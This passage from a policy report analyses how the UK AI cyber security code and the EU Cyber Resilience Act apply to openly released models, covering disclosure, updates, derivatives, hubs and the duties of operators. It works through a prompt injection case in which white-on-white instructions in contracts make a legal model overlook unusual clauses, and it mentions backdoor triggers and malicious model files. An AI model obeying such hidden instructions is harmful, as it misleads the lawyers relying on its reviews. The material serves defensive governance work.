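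Under 11.1, developers only have to provide security updates "where possible". DSIT's wording doesn't extend this exception to notifying operators, which is harder for an open publisher than making the update. DSIT also doesn't explain whether an update counts as possible if the developer can't afford it. A volunteer team, for example, may know how to repair its model but be unable to pay for the computing time. Even if that excuses the team from 11.1, it still has to warn operators under 3.2 and offer them some other protection under 11.1.1.

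### Following one flaw

Suppose the law firm notices that the legal model sometimes reports nothing unusual in contracts full of unusual clauses. Those contracts contain an instruction to give this answer, written in white text on a white background.

The firm writes to the address in the publisher's disclosure policy. Because the contract is confidential, it attaches a harmless contract that produces the same fault. The firm also gives the hash of its weights file, the version of the software that runs the model, and its settings, because the publisher has no logs to consult.

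The publisher then tries to reproduce the fault. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same contract may cause the fault on one run and not on the next. If the fault occurs in 3% of runs, 20 attempts will miss it more than half the time, and 100 attempts about one time in 20. The publisher shouldn't dismiss a report after a few clean runs.

Next, the publisher has to find the cause. If the original weights fail in the publisher's standard set-up, the fault is in something it released. Otherwise, the publisher can swap in the firm's compressed copy, software and instructions one at a time until the fault appears.

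| Where the flaw lies | Example | Who can fix it | What operators have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model obeys instructions hidden in documents | The publisher, through further training | Download a new model and evaluate it |
| Configuration files released with the weights | A template presents documents to the model as if they were the user's instructions | The publisher, by editing the file | Replace a small file and run a short test |
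| Loading software | A malicious model file can run code when it opens | The maintainers of that software | Update the software and keep the weights |
| Operator's set-up | The firm's program lets the model send emails without approval | The operator | Change their own system |

Nguyen and colleagues found examples of the last kind. Some programmers using models that a scanner had flagged had switched on an option that lets the model's repository run its own code on their computers. A publisher can warn against that setting but can't change it.

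If the flaw in the law firm's case is in the weights, the publisher needs several weeks to train the model to ignore hidden instructions. In the meantime, it posts a notice with a small program that removes invisible text from documents before they reach the model. When the new version has passed its tests, the publisher releases it under a new version number with a second notice. The publisher needs to sign both notices, because an attacker could forge a security warning to get people to install altered weights.

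DSIT recommends that warnings under 3.2 include "detailed descriptions of the risks", but attackers can also read public warnings. A company that hosts its model can fix the flaw before describing it, but an open publisher can't wait until everyone has updated, because some operators never will. It should immediately publish the list of affected versions and the temporary protection, and hold back the test contract until the new version is ready, when operators will need it to check that the fix works on their own systems.

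The publisher can count downloads of the new version, but it won't learn how many of those operators have stopped using the old one.

### A retrained model is not a patch

A software patch typically changes a few lines of code, so other programmers can read it and judge which functions it affects. Further training can slightly change millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell from the new values how the model will behave. The corrected legal model might ignore hidden instructions but also start to overlook genuine instructions in a contract's appendix, or summarise leases less accurately.

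Provision 7.3 requires Developers and System Operators to "re-run evaluations on released models" that they intend to use, so the law firm has to repeat its own tests before it switches. If it has trained the old version on its case files, it also has to repeat that training. It may reasonably decide to keep the old model and rely on the filter, especially if the flaw affects only documents from outside the firm.

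A publisher can make switching easier by releasing the security fix separately from new features, so operators have less to test. It can also publish the results of the same tests on the old and new versions, including those where the new version does worse.

Provision 11.3 recommends helping operators evaluate changes, for example through previews and "versioned APIs", which keep an older version of a hosted model available alongside the new one. People who download models can already keep older versions. The law firm can run both versions side by side for as long as it likes, whereas a hosting company may eventually switch the old one off.

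Sotiropoulos suggests previewing updates through a programme for vetted testers, who sign confidentiality agreements and receive instructions on how to host the model. This suits customers with support agreements and protects the details of an unannounced flaw. It doesn't help operators unknown to the developer, but they could use a public preview of any update that doesn't reveal such a flaw.

### Why fixes don't reach derivatives

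Fixing the original model doesn't fix the models that other people have made from it, and popular models have many of these. Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, had 151,448 derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day, according to a Hugging Face report from August 2026 quoted by Constellation Research. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claims more than 300,000, which may include models on other websites.

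The steps needed to pass on a fix depend on how the derivative was made. The table uses an earlier count of 134,553 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, including 1,761 of other kinds.

| Type of derivative | Number | How a fix can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, a small set of extra weights that works on top of the original model | 94,320 | The user combines it with the corrected model and checks that the two still work together |
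| Fine-tuned model | 28,908 | Its maker repeats the training, starting from the corrected model |
| Compressed model | 9,564 | Its maker compresses the corrected model |

The problem is somewhat smaller than it looks from the totals, because most of these derivatives are adapters. Fine-tuned models are the hardest to correct because their makers may have lost the training data or moved on to other projects. Some of these models may no longer have the flaw, since fine-tuning could have removed it. Their makers could use the publisher's test contract to check.

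Even simple fixes spread slowly. Nguyen and colleagues examined 24 models that others had fine-tuned from the flagged sentiment classifier. Only four used the safetensors format, although converting the rest would have removed the danger of hidden code without changing how the models behave. Most of the 24 had never been scanned, and the warning about the original model appeared only on its own page. These models all come from one family, and those in the old format don't necessarily contain the harmful code, because saving a model after training writes a new file. But if so few developers take a step that requires no retraining, a publisher shouldn't expect many to adopt a fix that requires it.

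Anyone who makes a derivative model is also a Developer, so provision 11.1 applies to them, but they have to learn about a flaw before they can address it. Sotiropoulos advises the fraud detection company to set up alerts for security notices about the models it builds on, which would be good advice for anyone who adapts a model.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch for organisations that reuse a fine-tuned model and have to deploy, block or patch it without full information about how its maker trained it. The patch needs no further training, so these organisations could apply it themselves instead of waiting for the maker. It would not replace security updates in general, because it is meant to restore safety behaviour that fine-tuning has weakened, and the study covers only models of one to two billion parameters.

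### Finding the descendants

A publisher that knew which models were derived from its own could warn their makers directly. Hugging Face lets uploaders add a tag that names the base model, and researchers have used these tags to draw family trees. One tree in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations, of which only 18 are direct children of IBM's model. If IBM wrote to the makers of those 18, the makers of the other 128 descendants would get the warning only if somebody passed it on.

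The trees also have gaps, because uploaders fill in the tags themselves. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had trained annotators record the origins and other details of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, because the site's metadata often lacked them. Of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, 22.2% had a parent listed. Some of the rest were presumably trained from scratch, so the share of missing links is unknown.

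A publisher could reach most users of a model family by notifying the makers of a few dozen popular derivatives, if use within the family is as concentrated as downloads are across Hugging Face. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Accounts that compress and repackage models deserve particular attention because, if a popular one replaces its copies, the correction reaches many operators who have never visited the original page. Longpre and colleagues found that one such account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of all downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, more than any original developer.

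Hugging Face could also display a warning on the page of every model tagged as derived from a flagged one. A derivative may not have inherited the flaw, so Hugging Face should word the warning as a request for the derivative's maker to check, not as a statement that the model is unsafe.

### How long old versions last

Old models remain popular for years. AI World counted more than 500 million downloads in one year for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. The AI Wire reports that in August 2026, none of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had been released that year.

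These figures exaggerate how many people actively use old models. AI World's data includes repeat downloads by the same user. Longpre and colleagues attribute the high counts for models from before 2023 to outdated software that fetches them automatically. For example, automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, downloaded OPT-125M, a small 2022 model that hardly anyone was using for real work.

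Download counts can also miss old copies that are still in use. If the law firm downloaded the legal model once in 2025 and still runs it every day, only the 2025 figures include that download. No available figure shows how long operators keep a version running, so a publisher should assume that any version it has released may still be in use.

### Vulnerability identifiers

Few operators read the release notes for everything they run. Many use scanners that compare their installed software with lists of known flaws. The best-known list is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number and records the affected product and versions.

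CVE works well for software that loads models. CVE-2025-32434, for example, is a flaw in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A malicious model file could run code even if the user had chosen a loading option intended to prevent this. The maintainers fixed it in version 2.6, so a scanner can look for older versions.

Weights are a worse fit. Users often want a language model to follow instructions in a document, so people may disagree about whether the law firm has found a vulnerability or a general limitation. Scanners also rely on product names and version numbers, so an entry for the legal model would not match a derivative published under another name.

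Companies that scan models use their own labels. The sentiment classifier is labeled PYTCH-100, a code from Protect AI's database for a type of threat. Many models can have the same code, so it doesn't identify a particular flaw or the version that fixes it.

A publisher should request a CVE number when the flaw is in software it maintains. For a flaw in the weights, it can assign the notice its own number and list the hashes of all affected files, so that operators can check their copies automatically. A compressed or fine-tuned copy will have a different hash, so the notice should also name the base model to help people who know where their copy came from recognise the problem.

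### Replies, changelogs and mailing lists

The guide's promise to respond to reports within 48 hours works even for operators the publisher doesn't know, because they contact the publisher. Sotiropoulos describes the general control as including timelines for both acknowledgement and resolution, but the open-access organisation commits only to a timeline for acknowledgement. Two days is also ambitious for volunteers with other jobs. A week would be better if they can keep to it and at least two people read the messages. The policy should also explain when a person who gets no reply may publish the flaw, for example after 90 days.

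A changelog reaches only people who return to the model's page, and the law firm has little reason to return once its system works. A mailing list is better because operators can subscribe without signing a contract or revealing what they use the model for. The publisher should keep a separate list for security notices, since people may ignore one that also announces every minor release.

The best time to invite operators to subscribe is when they download the model, because the publisher may never reach them again. The subscription link should therefore appear beside the download instructions and in the README file distributed with the weights. People who get the model from someone else will see the link only if that person has kept the README.

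### Sandboxes and automatic updates

For customers who can't leave an old version because it depends on outdated libraries, Sotiropoulos recommends sandboxing, which means running the program in an isolated environment where it can't reach the network or other files. This protects well against flaws in old loading software, because malicious code has little to steal and nowhere to send it. But a sandbox wouldn't stop the law firm's model from overlooking the same clauses. For flaws in the weights, a contingency plan under 11.1.1 needs other measures, such as a filter, a human check of certain answers or a recommendation to use a different model.

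Many operators will not see advice issued after a flaw appears. A publisher that supplies a ready-made package for running the model can block network access in that package by default. Everyone who uses the package then has this protection from the first day, even if they never read a notice.

Sotiropoulos also suggests automatic updates for "both open-source code and model weights", using tools that fetch, test and deploy each release. These tools run on the operator's machines, so the publisher can only provide them. The publisher can act more directly by replacing the old files on Hugging Face under the same name. Software that loads a model from there by name normally fetches the latest files unless the operator has specified a fixed version, so the replacement could reach many operators unknown to the publisher within days.

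It shouldn't do this with retrained weights. The law firm would get a model it had not evaluated, contrary to 7.3, and could not warn its lawyers beforehand, as 7.4 requires. Anyone who stole the publisher's password could also use this method to distribute a malicious model. Operators are safer if they pin the version they use and let their tools download and test new releases, with a person deciding when to switch. Replacing a faulty configuration file in place is easier to defend, if the publisher announces it and the change is small enough for others to read.

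### Incidents without contracts

Provision 10.3 recommends supporting End-users and Affected Entities during and after a cyber security incident, under a process "agreed in contracts with End-users". The publisher of the legal model has support agreements with System Operators such as the law firm, but the End-users are the firm's lawyers, who have no contract with the publisher. The recommendation about contracts therefore doesn't fit even the publisher's paying customers.

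In the open-access entry, Sotiropoulos replaces the contract with wiki pages, mailing lists, forums and help from outside researchers. These work for general advice, such as how to recognise a poisoned version, but not for investigating a particular break-in, because the law firm can't show its case files to volunteers on a forum. A publisher can meet the spirit of 10.3 by explaining on its website, before any incident, what help it gives to everyone and what it offers only to customers.

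The incident plan in 6.5 needs little change. An open publisher should plan for the theft of its hub account or signing key as well as for flaws in the model. Its recovery plan covers its own training systems and download pages, while operators need plans for their copies. Developers also have to test the plan. The legal-model team could pretend that someone has replaced its weights, then measure how long it takes to restore the genuine files and warn subscribers. The team should send the warning through a channel that doesn't depend on the hub, in case the attacker controls the model's page there.

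### What volunteers can promise

The Code sets no deadline for updates and no minimum support period. UK guidance on public-sector code is stricter. According to *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026), the Government Digital Service and DSIT issued guidance in May 2026 that teams need a named owner, a route for reporting flaws and deadlines for patches before they publish code. A team that can't meet the standard should fix the system or shut it down. A model publisher can't shut down copies that others have downloaded, so it has to decide before release whether it can support the model.

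Volunteers can't safely promise to retrain a model, because they may not have the money or computing time next year, but they can promise to read reports, post notices about confirmed flaws, and correct the configuration files and software they maintain. A year from each release is a realistic period for these commitments. Longpre and colleagues observe that better or more efficient versions of models typically appear well within a year, so most operators will have a newer version to switch to. A publisher that earns money from support agreements can offer its customers a longer period. It should release any fix it produces for them to everyone, since posting the file costs almost nothing.

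The team should put the end date for support on the download page from the start. On that date, it should mark the model as unsupported and leave the old notices and hashes online. If someone else has agreed to take over, the team should name them on the page. Otherwise, it should tell operators that nobody is reading reports any more.

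## Who takes on the duties that the developer cannot perform?

Casper and colleagues point out that open models often go through several stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries. For example, one company might train the legal model further on property law, a hub might store the result, a cloud company might run it for customers, and a law firm might build a research tool on it. Somebody else might run it on a home computer. These people and companies can do things the publisher can't, but the Code gives duties only to those who fit one of its roles.

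### Roles between publication and use

| Who | What they do | Role in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner | Trains the model further and publishes the result | Developer |
| Company that adapts and deploys | Trains the model further and uses it in its own service | Developer and System Operator |
| Hosting company | Runs the model for other organisations | System Operator |
| Organisation that deploys | Runs the model unchanged for its staff or customers | System Operator |
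| Model hub | Stores the files for download | Unclear; probably none for storage alone |
| Vendor | Passes on models made by others | Probably none |
| Person at home | Runs the model for private purposes | End-user |

An organisation can become a Developer without changing the model's weights, because DSIT's definition includes anyone who creates an AI system. If the law firm writes software that searches its case files and passes the results to the model, the firm is probably a Developer of that system as well as its System Operator.

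Hosting companies are System Operators because they deploy models for others under contract. Open licences make such services easy to start. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) reports that these licences frequently allow outside companies to run a model commercially, often without a fee.

If the law firm uses a hosting company, both are System Operators, and the Code doesn't divide the duties between them. Suppose the host keeps every prompt for 30 days. Under provision 10.1, the law firm has to tell its lawyers how and where others store their data. DSIT requires an external Developer to supply that information, but the model's publisher doesn't know what the host does with prompts. The host knows, but 10.1 requires it to inform only End-users. The firm should therefore ask for the information in its contract with the host, as part of the checks on external providers that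 2.7 requires.

### Hubs and vendors

A hub that only stores files is probably outside the Code, like the vendors that DSIT refers to its software and cyber governance codes instead. But Hugging Face, the largest hub, also lets customers run models on hosted services through an Inference API, which its *Terms of Service* cover. Hugging Face is a System Operator for the copies of models run this way.

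Hugging Face also provides tools for converting model files and loading them into programs on people's own computers, according to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026). If it converts a publisher's weights to another format itself, one could argue that it has adapted the model and must publish a hash for the new file as a Developer. DSIT doesn't say whether conversion counts as adaptation.

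Vendors' terms can be just as hard to classify. Wallaroo Labs, which offers open-source models through Microsoft's Azure marketplace, states that it has not customised, trained or modified them and is not responsible for their outputs. The first statement suggests that it is not a Developer of them. Regardless of its disclaimer about outputs, whether it is a System Operator depends on whether it deploys the models for customers.

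### Justifying a poorly documented model

Under 7.2, System Operators that use or adapt a model that is "not well-documented or secured" must be able to justify the choice in writing. They must also have a risk assessment and mitigating controls (7.2.1) and share the documentation with End-users (7.2.2).

In Sotiropoulos' example, the fraud detection company finds a model on a public hub that raises fewer false alarms than any rival. It has no model card, which would normally describe its purpose, training and limits, and its developer can't provide more details. The company records how it compared the alternatives, scans the file for hidden code and tests the model against manipulated inputs. It then tries the model on low-risk cases under close monitoring and tells the customers involved. To help with testing, it also hires former members of the team that built the model. Only this last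 measure is likely to reveal how the model was made, and few operators could find or afford such people.

The Code puts a stricter duty on operators than on developers when it comes to model documentation. Developers "should" share their design documentation (8.1) and test findings (9.3), but operators "shall" justify using a model without them. If a developer publishes a model with a one-line description instead of the recommended documentation, and 1,000 organisations deploy it, the Code requires each of them to do a risk assessment.

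Provision 10.2 partly corrects this. An external Developer "shall" give operators all the information they need to guide End-users, and 10.2.1 includes limitations and failure modes in that guidance, so a publisher that leaves them out has arguably failed to meet a requirement. A publisher can't know every use of its model, so "all necessary information" should mean whatever is true of the model regardless of setting.

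DSIT's provision 7.2 also applies only to System Operators. A fine-tuner who starts from an undocumented model and publishes the result without deploying it must check the original model under 2.4, but doesn't have to justify the choice to the people who download the new version.

### What operators need from the publisher

| Provision | Operator's duty | Information from the publisher | What happens without it |
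|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2, 7.2.1 | Justify and assess a poorly documented model | Data sources, known weaknesses, maintenance plans | The operator can test the model but not assess its training history |
| 7.3 | Re-run evaluations | Tests, settings and original scores | The operator can run new tests but can't check the published results |
| 9.2 | Test before deployment | Test cases, instructions and answers to questions | The operator works alone or pays a specialist |
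| 10.1 | Explain how the system uses data | Whether the supplied software sends data to anyone | The operator has to inspect the software or its network traffic |
| 10.2 | Guide End-users | Limits, failure modes and safe settings | End-users may discover weaknesses through mistakes |

Provision 9.2 requires operators to test a system before deployment "with support from Developers", but DSIT doesn't define support. A company that sells a model can assign an engineer to answer questions, while a publisher that doesn't know its operators can offer only written material and perhaps a public forum. Sotiropoulos's open-access entry for 9.2 recommends community testing of early versions and automated tests, but both help the publisher test its own model, so they don't resolve how it should support operators. An operator whose publisher has closed down couldn't comply with 9.2 if it were taken literally.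 It would be fairer to accept a published set of tests, with instructions, as support.

For provision 7.3, Sotiropoulos lets the chatbot's builder consult the model provider's evaluations instead of running its own. The law firm could do the same if it runs the published model file unchanged, but not if it uses a compressed copy that the publisher never tested.

Provision 10.1 is usually easier to meet with a downloaded model. If the law firm runs the model on its own machines, the publisher only needs to confirm that any software it supplies sends no data back. The firm controls the storage, so it can answer its lawyers' other questions itself.

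### How complete the documentation is

Popular models nearly always have a model card, but the card may not be useful. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. However, the safety sections often contained general statements, such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the model was tested or when its safeguards failed. The cards also rarely disclosed whether the developer had trained the model on another model's outputs, which could pass on that model's weaknesses.

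The paper found no meaningful link between how often a model was downloaded and how thoroughly its card covered governance. Documentation practices varied by developer instead, so the law firm shouldn't assume that a popular model is well documented.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found model cards for 67% of all models on the hub, and the median card was about 238 words long. Erfan and colleagues, who left out rarely downloaded models, found dataset information for 39.4%, technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. Their software probably missed some information, since it found no statement of intended use for any model. The difference between groups is more reliable than these totals. They found technical limitations listed for 49% of models with both a research paper and a named dataset, compared with 7% of models with neither.

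Studies differ on how often model cards include evaluation results, which operators need for 7.3. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 model cards, but *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) found no evaluation information in about 74% of 500. The studies examined different samples and may have applied different standards. Even when a card includes scores, the operator also needs the test and its settings to repeat the evaluation.

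### What hubs do now

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the company scans every file each time someone uploads a change. If a file is unsafe, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file. It also displays results from outside scanners, including those of Protect AI and JFrog. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, code inside model weights is not always malicious, so JFrog analyses the code to reduce false alarms.

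These scans cover part of an operator's risk assessment under 7.2.1. They look for dangerous files but don't test whether a model obeys instructions hidden in a contract. An older Hugging Face page, *Pickle Scanning*, warns that its check is not foolproof and that users are responsible for deciding whether a file is safe.

Uploaders are "solely responsible" for what they upload to Hugging Face under the May 2026 terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service* (2026). But the company reserves the right to intervene. Its policy makes malicious code subject to immediate action, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. For models that the community flags as high risk, Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* lists milder steps before disabling access: showing the model less prominently, asking the owner to restrict who can download it, or asking the owner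 to make it private.

Anyone can report a repository, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that this opens a public discussion. This is useful for a malicious file because other users see the warning, but a flaw that attackers don't yet know about should instead be reported to the publisher's private contact address under 6.4.

When a hub removes a model, that does not affect copies elsewhere, and the same is true when a publisher withdraws one. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users then moved them to Hugging Face in an organised archiving effort.

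Tse and colleagues describe distribution platforms and the organisations that deploy models as the main remaining places to check customers and monitor use. A platform can check customers by restricting downloads, but it can't see what happens on the computers of a deploying organisation, such as a law firm. If storing models is outside the Code, a platform could also stop scanning and restricting downloads without breaching it.

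### Passing duties on through a licence

A publisher could try to fill these gaps by making operators promise to test the model, monitor it and install updates. This works for customers who sign a support agreement, but is much less certain for people who only download the files. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* explains that extra terms need the user's consent or some legal equivalent, and that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Courts may also decide that model weights have no human author and therefore no copyright protection, which would undermine licences based on copyright.

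Requiring users to accept the terms before downloading would make consent easier to prove, at least for the first recipient. But the publisher would still have to find out that an operator had skipped its tests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence prohibited, as a sign that legal terms offer little practical protection once the weights are public. It concludes that developers should instead take responsibility through risk assessments before release.

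### Can operators do the work?

There is a good argument for giving more duties to operators. A law firm that runs an open-source model, for example, knows which documents the model will read, who will see the answers and what harm an error could cause. It can also inspect the logs and switch the system off. The model's publisher could run thousands of tests and still miss a fault that appears only when the model uses the firm's document store.

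But this argument applies only to risks that depend on the setting. Every operator of the same file needs to know where its training data came from and how well it resists common attacks. The publisher can investigate those questions once, using records that nobody else has, whereas operators would repeat the work with less information and couldn't do some of it at all. For example, an operator's tests under 9.2 can miss a backdoor's trigger, so they can't replace the publisher's records of the training data.

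Operators also need staff and money. *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, guidance from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) based largely on the European Standard, gives the example of a large government department that handles several hundred thousand public enquiries a year. The department runs an open-source model on a private cloud to keep control of citizens' data. It chooses the model partly for its provenance, maintenance and security advisories, and records in advance what would make it switch to another.

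The department assigns a dedicated engineering team and hires a specialist company. It brings in outside testers, tracks security notices for the model and its software, arranges annual penetration tests, and plans what to do if nobody fixes a critical flaw. NCSC-IE recommends that organisations agree with the developer how to cooperate during an incident. In this example, the department makes that agreement with the specialist company, which is a practical substitute when the model's publisher has not signed one.

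In NCSC-IE's simpler example, a department of about 500 staff uses a vendor's AI assistant in a web browser. The vendor runs the model, while the department sets rules for staff and reviews the vendor's security certificates, data handling and commitments to report incidents. The rural organisation that advises farmers may have fewer resources than either department. If it runs an open model itself, it takes on duties that the larger department needed a team and a contractor to perform. It could pay a hosting company to do some of the work, but would lose part of the control that makes a downloaded model attractive.

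### Duties without a holder

The gap in duties is widest when someone runs a model at home. DSIT defines a Developer as an organisation or an individual, but a System Operator only as a business or organisation. A private person who downloads a model and runs it unchanged is therefore an End-user, whose only explicit duty in the Code is to protect sensitive data under 5.4. In this case, nobody has to justify the choice of model, test the system before use or keep logs.

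Some of these duties have little purpose when someone runs a model at home. Provision 10.1 exists so that operators tell people what happens to their data, but a home user already controls the computer. Testing still matters, especially if the model can read the user's email or delete files.

The Code places almost no duties on a private user who only runs a model, but a user who fine-tunes it on a private diary becomes a Developer. Read literally, provision 6.4 would then require that user to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy for a model nobody else can use, which is far too heavy a duty for a private user.

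The makers of the software that runs models on home computers could help, for example by having it reject unsafe file formats or block network access by default. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* notes that weights are useful only with such software, suitable file formats and conversion scripts. But the software's makers don't create the model or deploy it for anyone, and it is unclear whether they count as Developers of an AI system. The paper proposes that publishers of models above a certain size supply tested software and conversion scripts themselves. This is meant to keep open models usable on different hardware, but it would also make home users less dependent on files and programs from strangers.

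Other duties have a holder in the Code but nobody to perform them in practice.

| Situation | Duty | Who could still help |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher has stopped work | Support operators' tests (9.2); provide updates (11.1) | A paid specialist, or volunteers who take over the project |
| The publisher kept no record of its public training data | Document the sources (8.2) | Former members of the development team, if anyone can find them |
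| The publisher doesn't know who downloaded the model | Notify operators of threats and updates (3.2, 11.1) | The hub, for downloads it can link to an account |

In the last case, the hub could forward a security notice to account holders without giving the publisher their names, but the Code doesn't require it to.

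## How do existing laws divide duties for openly released models?

The UK Code is voluntary, so an impossible duty in it does limited damage. Lawmakers have to be more careful, because a regulator could fine a company for failing to do something impossible. In the European Union, the relevant laws are the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software in general. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. Several of these laws limit or end the duties of a developer that gives its product away, or move them to someone else.

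### Products that leave the manufacturer

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It entered into force in December 2024, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must assess a product's security risks before selling it, and handle its vulnerabilities for a support period of normally at least five years. They must also attach the CE marking, which declares that the product meets EU requirements.

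The EU Cyber Resilience Act applies most naturally to downloadable models, where the UK Code is hardest to apply. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official guidance, explains that software is in scope when users download or install it and operate it themselves, but usually not when a company runs it remotely. A company that sells a model as a download may therefore have duties that a company offering a hosted model through an API doesn't have.

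Many of the duties suit a manufacturer that can't see or control the copies it has sold. When attackers exploit a vulnerability, the manufacturer has to inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If it doesn't inform them in time, a national response team may do so instead. A manufacturer that is closing down has to warn users "by any means available and to the extent possible". Provision 11.1 of the UK Code, which covers notifying operators, has no such qualification.

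Under Article 13(10), a manufacturer that has released substantially modified versions may limit vulnerability fixes to the latest one if users of older versions can get it free and without paying to adapt their hardware or software. This would spare a model publisher from retraining every old version. But the law firm would still have to repeat its tests and its own fine-tuning, and it isn't clear whether those count as adaptation costs.

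The Act also requires a manufacturer to include a "clear justification" in its technical documentation when a requirement doesn't fit a product. Authorities can ask to see this documentation. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) added that the manufacturer should assess the remaining risk, use other protections and check periodically whether the requirement still doesn't fit. This is stricter than the UK guide's "not applicable" label, which often comes without a reason.

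### When free software counts as a commercial product

The Act applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and it treats free and open-source software more leniently. To qualify as free and open-source, software must have openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. If the publisher doesn't make money from the software, the European Union doesn't regard the supply as commercial, even if companies paid for its development.

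Publishers make money in many ways, so much of the Commission's draft consists of examples.

| How the publisher supplies the software | Does it count as placed on the market? |
|---|---|
| Free, with a link for voluntary donations | No |
| Free, with optional support sold separately | No |
| A free version and a paid version with support | Only the paid version |
| Security fixes only for people who donate | Yes |
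| Free, but users buy other services through it | Yes |
| Free, but users must allow their personal data to be used for advertising | Yes |
| Sold by a non-profit that spends all surplus on its non-profit aims | No |

The legal model's publisher, which sells support agreements, falls in the second row as long as everyone can download the same model. If it offered a special edition to customers with a support agreement, it would become the manufacturer of that edition. Reserving security fixes for those customers would risk the same result, so the publisher has a legal as well as a practical reason to release every fix to everyone.

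The lenient treatment of support services is legally uncertain. A recital, or introductory paragraph, in the Act lists charging more for technical support than it costs to provide as a possible sign of commercial activity. The European Commission reads this narrowly and asks whether people have to pay to get the software itself. But its guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle how the recital should be read. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, the Commission approved the content of the final guidance on 27 July 2026 but will formally adopt it only when all the language versions are ready.

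Requiring registration before download would give a publisher a list of recipients for security notices, but it may conflict with the Commission's draft, which requires the source code to be publicly available without restrictions or conditions. Collecting personal data as a condition of use can also make the supply commercial, unless the publisher uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A voluntary mailing list for security notices avoids both problems.

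### Lighter duties for stewards

Much commercial software depends on components that their publishers give away. The European Union created the role of *open-source software steward* for organisations that provide long-term support for such components and keep them viable. A steward must be a legal person, such as a company or foundation, and the software must be intended for commercial activities. An individual who publishes a model without making money from it can't be a steward and has no duties under the Act.

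If the legal model counts as software, its publisher would probably be a steward, because the publisher maintains the model and businesses build on it. A company that publishes both a free and a paid version is a steward for the free version and a manufacturer for the paid one.

A steward's main duty under the European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) is to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, effective handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting by the software's developers. Stewards must also cooperate with the authorities that supervise products. They don't have to assess conformity or guarantee a support period, they can't use the CE marking, and they are exempt from the Act's administrative fines.

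Their reporting duties depend on what they do for the project:

- A steward that only manages a brand, organises events or collects donations doesn't have to report anything.
- A steward that runs the servers for development has to report severe security incidents on them.
- A steward that also provides engineers has to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, once it becomes aware of them.

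This division matches duties to what each organisation can know. The legal-model team trains the model and runs its own servers, so it would have to report both kinds of event. It wouldn't have to monitor other people's copies, because its duty to report begins only when it becomes aware of a problem.

The European Union states that storing software on an open repository doesn't in itself make the host a commercial supplier, and the European Commission gives the example of a package repository that has no duties. But the Cyber Resilience Act lists hosting among the forms of sustained support that stewards provide. The definition of a steward requires support for "specific products", which a hub that stores a million models for anyone who uploads them probably doesn't provide. The boundary is less clear for organisations that occasionally help a few projects. The Cybersecurity Coalition's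 *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) criticises the final text for not exempting those that give only incidental support.

The Act also allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software. Public authorities or companies that use a component could start and pay for an attestation, so a publisher without money could still have its work checked.

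### Selling a product with an open model inside

If a software company builds an openly released legal model into a contract-checking program that customers install on their computers, the company is the program's manufacturer and is fully responsible for its security, even though it got the model for free. The European Commission explains that this responsibility doesn't extend to whether the model complies as a separate component. A law firm that only uses the model for its own work isn't a manufacturer.

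The company must exercise due diligence when it chooses components. The European Union suggests four checks: whether the component has a CE marking, whether it gets regular security updates, whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it, and how it performs in additional security tests. The first and third checks reveal little about a free model, because a steward can't put the CE marking on it and vulnerability databases rarely cover model weights. The company therefore has to rely on the publisher's record of updates and on its own tests.

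The publisher of the legal model can't see the inputs to the contract-checking program, a problem that the UK Code leaves with the publisher. Article 13(6) addresses it by requiring a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component to report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has developed. The company that sells the program would therefore have to tell the publisher about any flaw it found in the model. According to the Cybersecurity Coalition, the final guidance lets companies use established disclosure channels for this instead of a prescribed format.

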